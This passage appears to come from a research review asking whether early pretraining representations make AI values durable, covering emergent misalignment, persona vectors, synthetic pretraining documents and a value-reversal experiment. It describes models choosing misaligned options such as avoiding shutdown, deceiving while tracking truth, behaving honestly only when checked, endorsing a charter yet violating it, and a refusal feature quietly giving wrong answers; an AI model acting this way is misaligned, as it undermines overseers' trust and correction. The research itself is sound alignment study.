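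The strongest of these features, named the "toxic persona" feature, fires on pretraining text that quotes morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made such answers less common. The change in its activation also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison.

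Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to represent many kinds of character during pretraining. On this account, training on bad advice strengthens a character who would give it, because that is an easy way to lower the loss, and this also brings out the character's other behaviour. In the model trained on insecure code, 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove nearly all the misalignment.

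The steering experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning made more use of something GPT-4o already represented. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning created nothing new, because the dictionary was learned from pretraining text and kept fixed, so it could show an old feature growing stronger but not a new one appearing. Wang and colleagues expected the representations to stay similar because the fine-tuning was brief, and they note that longer training might require crosscoders.

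Two later studies test this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies persona directions before any misaligned version of the model exists, so fine-tuning could not have created them. It then intervenes on these directions, using random directions as a control. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) extends the analysis to several models and kinds of data. In every model, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play grew stronger, while those for refusal and the assistant's identity weakened. But most of the features with the largest changes had no apparent connection to alignment, so persona features explain only part of what fine-tuning does.

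### Where post-training adds structure

Supervised fine-tuning seems to add more new features than RL does. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) fitted one crosscoder to a base Qwen model, a version with supervised fine-tuning and a version with RL. The supervised version had many features largely specific to it, far more than the RL version had. The exact numbers are uncertain because Minder and colleagues showed that crosscoders can make shared features look new.

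Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, found a similar contrast in attention heads. After a Qwen model was trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, about two-thirds of the heads in its original circuits remained and many new ones had joined. Supervised fine-tuning also added heads steadily, and most of them lasted. Fewer heads joined during RL, and many of them soon dropped out.

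Whether the new heads do the reasoning is less clear. Removing some of them from a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Removing such heads from the 7-billion-parameter model raised its score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The prompts used to find the circuits also began in each model's own style of answer, so some of the new heads may reflect differences in the text.

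*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides the best counterexample. It tests whether a model can detect that researchers have added the direction for a concept, such as "bread", to its residual stream. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an added concept about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The post-trained version reported one in 39% of trials where a concept had been added at the main setting, and gave no false alarms.

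In the public checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B, this ability appears after DPO. The false-alarm rate was 11.5 percentage points higher than the detection rate after supervised fine-tuning, but after DPO the detection rate was 9.8 points higher. Applying DPO directly to the base model also produced the ability, but shuffling the preference labels removed nearly all the effect.

In Gemma, the circuit has a set of features that promote the answer "No" by default and many earlier features that suppress them when something has disturbed the residual stream. The main "No" feature showed the same pattern of response in the base model, only much more weakly, although the paper's abstract describes the circuit as absent from base models. In OLMo, one pass through 5,000 preference pairs was enough to produce the ability, which suggests that DPO may have connected parts that already existed. Copying the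 base model's weights for the most important MLP layer into the post-trained Gemma, as Gupta and colleagues did with attention heads, would help to show whether post-training built the detector or mainly changed its inputs.

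## Whether persistent representations are evidence of durable values

A model can represent honesty without being honest, so the survival of much pretrained structure through post-training does not by itself show that values instilled early would also last. A value here means a stable disposition to make certain choices. A model values honesty if it chooses honest options across many situations, including ones unlike its training data and ones where a lie would help it finish its task.

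### The inference and who relies on it

The strongest version of the inference has four premises:

1. Many representations that form early in pretraining last to the end of training.
2. Representations that matter for values, such as those of honesty, harm and character, are among them.
3. The finished model still uses the representations that last.
4. The representations it uses govern its choices in new situations as well as familiar ones.

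If all four hold, training that shapes these representations early should have a lasting effect on what the model chooses.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, come closest to treating persistent representations as evidence of durable values. They found that directions for character traits form early and survive post-training, and they conclude that the natural time to intervene is during pretraining, especially its earliest stages. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, also expect values to persist better if a model has them from the start, and cite critical periods in image networks as part of the evidence. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, think early tendencies may be hard to overwrite, but their reason is that pretraining supplies most of the data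 a model sees, which would apply equally to data from late in pretraining.

### Directions for character traits

Dictionary studies of Pythia found lasting features that mostly concern tokens, text boundaries and grammar, but these studies could easily have missed features for honesty or cruelty. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for such traits directly in 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B.

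The researchers gave each checkpoint a description of a character called Alex, who either intended harm or was harmless, and had it continue the text. A second model discarded continuations that were incoherent or out of character. The persona vector for "evil" is the difference between the average activations on the remaining continuations of each type. The researchers made similar vectors for sycophancy, rudeness and humour, then added each one to the residual stream to see whether the model expressed the trait more.

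The first usable trait vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens, though the humour vector had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The representations may have formed earlier, because the method needs a model that can already write coherent text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also added vectors from early checkpoints to the finished assistant, which still made it express the corresponding traits. This is good evidence that some representations relevant to values form early and remain available.

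How far they stay the same is less clear. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. They may steer the finished model only through their small component along the final direction, which would explain why vectors from later checkpoints generally worked better. The "evil" continuations also expressed more cruelty for its own sake as training went on. In a second model, Apertus 8B, "evil" vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

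Steering also cannot show that a model relies on a direction when it is not being steered. The "evil" direction survives in OLMo 3's assistant, but this does not imply that the assistant values harm. The vector is a difference between harmful and harmless characters, so its reverse could just as accurately be called a harmlessness vector. A model must distinguish the two kinds of character to predict novels and news reports well. The direction can last because this distinction stays useful, whichever kind of character the assistant ends up resembling.

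### Honesty features in a dishonest model

The same problem affects representations of truth. A model that lies reliably has to keep track of what is true to avoid saying it. A persistent feature for "this statement is false" could help a model correct a user's mistake or deceive the user, and it might fire the same way in both cases.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary experiments in which a refusal feature made a model less accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice test questions correctly. When each question came with a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Features that detect harm had combined with the refusal feature to turn attention away from the correct option. Steering against this single feature brought accuracy back to 93%, so the model still had most of the information it needed. In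 this setting the refusal feature produced wrong answers rather than open refusals, which someone who found it at an early checkpoint might not have predicted.

A representation may also persist but have little influence on the output, like GPT-2's bypassed toxic neurons. A disposition may persist while the components it depends on change, as happened with verb agreement in Pythia-1B. Two models can also behave alike for different reasons. One might answer honestly because it represents the user's interests, and another because it predicts that someone will check. Their answers could match on every test and differ only when a check seems unlikely. An honesty feature that formed early and persists in an honest model is therefore evidence of an early value only if removing it makes the model less honest.

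### Pretraining on stories about AI

Behavioural experiments test the model's choices directly. Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and a further 50 billion in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining with higher-quality data. One model had ordinary data, and another had data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two had ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

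The researchers then gave the models questions that each described a scenario with two options. One option, such as avoiding shutdown, was misaligned but useful for many goals. The researchers had written the synthetic documents around 2,671 of these questions, with thousands for each. Another 1,503 questions, based on a textbook, had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before post-training.

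| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. On the questions with matching documents, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. Pretraining data can therefore affect a model's choices even after substantial later training. However, each condition was run only once, and the post-training safety data mostly concerned misuse by users rather than deception or power-seeking by AI. Post-training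 aimed at deception and power-seeking might have removed the difference.

The effect also appeared when Tice and colleagues added aligned documents to the ordinary model's training only in the last 1%. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. The late-trained model had only about a tenth as many tokens of aligned documents in its training data. Before post-training, late documents had a larger effect than documents spread over the whole run.

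After post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI also chose the misaligned option less often than the model trained on ordinary data. This result is harder to explain, because a model that simply adopted the character described in its training data should have chosen that option more often. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Documents about misaligned AI did cause a lasting increase in misalignment when they were introduced late.

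OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a similar puzzle in a more capable model. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, then gave it reasoning training without any safety training. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, aligned documents still helped and misaligned ones still hurt, but less than in the original study. On most tests of ordinary chat, models trained on either kind of document scored similarly, and as well as or better than a model trained on neither. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

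OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may make alignment more salient, so that the model learns good behaviour more efficiently in later training. On this account, the model retains a tendency to recognise when a situation raises questions of alignment, but its preference between the options comes mostly from something other than these documents.

Several other internal changes could explain Tice and colleagues' results. The model might have learned that AI assistants behave well and applied this to itself. It might have become better at recognising which option an AI developer would approve of, or linked the wording of certain scenarios to certain answers. The low rate on textbook questions counts against a purely word-for-word association, but not against the other explanations. Each explanation would lead to different behaviour outside the test, but choice rates alone cannot distinguish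 between them. Tice and colleagues leave the internal analysis to later work.

### A persona from the first token

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* provides the best evidence that timing matters. Its main models have 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. The researchers inserted first-person comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Each comment evaluated the preceding text against a constitution, a set of principles for the assistant. The comments followed a special marker that was later used to introduce the assistant's replies. They averaged 53 tokens and made up only about 0.55% of the training mix.

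One model's training data included these comments throughout pretraining, and another's included them only in midtraining. Both models then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations written in the voice of the same persona. The researchers measured how often each model favoured the risky option in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. The model with comments from the start favoured that option 19 percentage points less often than the other model. In a smaller pair of models, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the gap was about 4 points.

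The larger model with comments from the start also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the model with late comments and the ordinary model ranked learning and creativity highest. However, late comments protected the model at least as well as early ones against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

This comparison is much closer than most because both models learned from the same comments. But the early comments continued throughout training, so the experiment compares long exposure with late exposure and does not test whether an early value survives once the data stop supporting it. The late comments also came while the learning rate was falling, which may have limited how much they could change the model. Training a model on the comments only in the first tenth of pretraining would test persistence more directly.

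Minder and colleagues found that the benefit also depended on post-training. When they replaced the persona's answers with the original answers to the same prompts, most of the extra benefit on moral dilemmas disappeared. The pretrained model was the same in both cases, so it still had whatever it had learned from the comments, but that learning did not guide the assistant's choices. They call the connection between the pretrained persona and the assistant "persona binding".

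Another test shows that information from pretraining can reach the assistant without further reinforcement. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model trained with comments from the start still cited the missing article at 21% of its normal rate on average, while the ordinary model never did. This shows that the model remembered the principles and could apply them in conversation, but not that it would act on them.

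Minder and colleagues also removed a direction associated with refusal from the models' residual streams. Resistance to jailbreaks collapsed in all the models, but those with comments from the start still did better than the others on the moral dilemmas. After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, every model did worse on the dilemmas, but the same models still did better than the rest. Minder and colleagues conclude that values lie deeper than refusals. The intervention shows that the advantage does not depend entirely on the refusal direction. It does not identify the representation the advantage does depend on, or show whether that representation formed in the first few percent of training or much later.

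All these results come from one run per condition. The researchers scored the dilemmas from the probabilities the models gave to each option, because small models often hedged or refused when they answered freely. This is a reasonable way to measure a preference between two options, but it does not show that a model would act on that preference over a long task.

### When later training points the other way

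*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used post-training that agreed with the values in the pretraining data. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when some of the later data disagree. They used models of up to 110 billion parameters in a fictional setting where an AI assigns ships to trade routes. One group of models was trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair-dealing rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

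The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 decisions for which both motives led to the same choice, and tested them on decisions where the motives conflicted. The charter-trained version of the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit-trained version chose profit 92% of the time. The earlier documents therefore determined how each model generalized from the same ambiguous examples.

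This preference was easy to reverse. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, favoured profit over the charter, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the opposite experiment, the profit-trained model chose profit 46% of the time, down from 92%. The documents about the charter contained 190 million tokens, thousands of times as many as the conflicting examples.

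The reversed model still recited and endorsed the charter's rules about as often as the model that followed them, and its answers still expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit. Similarly, models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes quoted the charter in their written reasoning and then chose the cheaper ship. Training can therefore remove a model's disposition to act on a value without removing its knowledge of that value or even its stated commitment to it. A researcher who checked only whether the model still represented the charter would probably have concluded that the value had lasted.

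Baines and colleagues also tested whether the models would follow rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. Reading about the charter raised adherence to two such rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains were smaller when the documents described these rules without showing an AI following them. This matters for safety because developers cannot demonstrate good behavior for every situation a model might face.

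Values may be less fragile in general than the charter results suggest. The setting was fictional, so nothing else in pretraining supported the charter, and the conflicting examples came from the same task as the test. The other 98% of the fine-tuning examples fitted both motives equally well, so only the conflicting examples distinguished the motives, and they all favored the same one. A widely useful disposition such as honesty might be harder to reverse, since many kinds of text and later tasks would support it.

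Unrelated training can also weaken a value. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The resulting model scored 77% on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. After 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training, the advantage was gone.

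The comparison between documents and questions is uneven, because the model trained on documents learned from about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the model trained on questions from about 0.2 million. The loss of the advantage is more informative about persistence. However, that result comes from a small amount of training added to a finished model, and values acquired over hundreds of billions of tokens may be more robust.

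Anthropic's interpretability team reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026), for example, training a model on ethical dilemmas much like those in a test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour more widely. The kind of training data therefore affects generalisation, even when all the interventions come after ordinary pretraining.

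### What defenders of the inference can reply

The survival of an early feature does not prove that a value remains, but durable values must require persistence in a weak sense. If two models have identical post-training but choose differently because of their pretraining, something in their weights has carried the difference. That something need not be the feature that early training formed, because another feature could have taken over its role. Losing the early feature therefore does not prove that the value is gone.

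A more promising reply is that early data influence which features are easiest for later training to use. Post-training examples rarely establish why an assistant should behave as it does, so a model may adopt whichever explanation its earlier training has made most available. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. The charter experiment gave the same result when the fine-tuning data were ambiguous. On this view, early representations must be present when post-training begins to select among them, but they need not control behaviour throughout training.

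Such an influence works like a prior, a starting bias that later evidence can strengthen or overturn. With only ambiguous examples, the charter-trained model favoured the charter by 9 to 1. With 164 conflicting examples, the odds were about 7 to 1 against it, a 60-fold change, or about 2.5% per example if their effects multiply. Ambiguous examples would not shift the odds, since both motives predict the same answer. A bias from early data could therefore last through any amount of training that does not bear on it, then disappear after a few hundred examples that conflict with it.

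This would explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Tice and colleagues' post-training contained little about the risks they tested, and the effect of their documents lasted. Minder and colleagues' post-training supported the persona, and the persona's values showed in the assistant's choices. In the charter experiment, a small amount of data that contradicted the earlier documents was enough to reverse their effect. This explanation does not cover why unrelated training removed the compassion for animals, unless ordinary instruction data favour a more neutral assistant. Some values therefore probably also fade through interference.

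The reply supports a role for pretraining, but not specifically for its first few percent. Li and colleagues added their documents after pretraining, and the documents Tice and colleagues added late worked nearly as well as a much larger number spread throughout. Only *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found a clear advantage for starting early, but its comments continued throughout training, so it did not test early exposure alone.

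Later training can also produce dispositions that are hard to remove. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This result is hard to reconcile with Minder and colleagues' conclusion that post-training cannot install values the model did not learn in pretraining. Both could be right if reinforcement learning strengthened dispositions the models had already learned in pretraining. But ordinary web text contains examples of almost every human value, so nearly any value that appears after post-training could have had some basis in pretraining.
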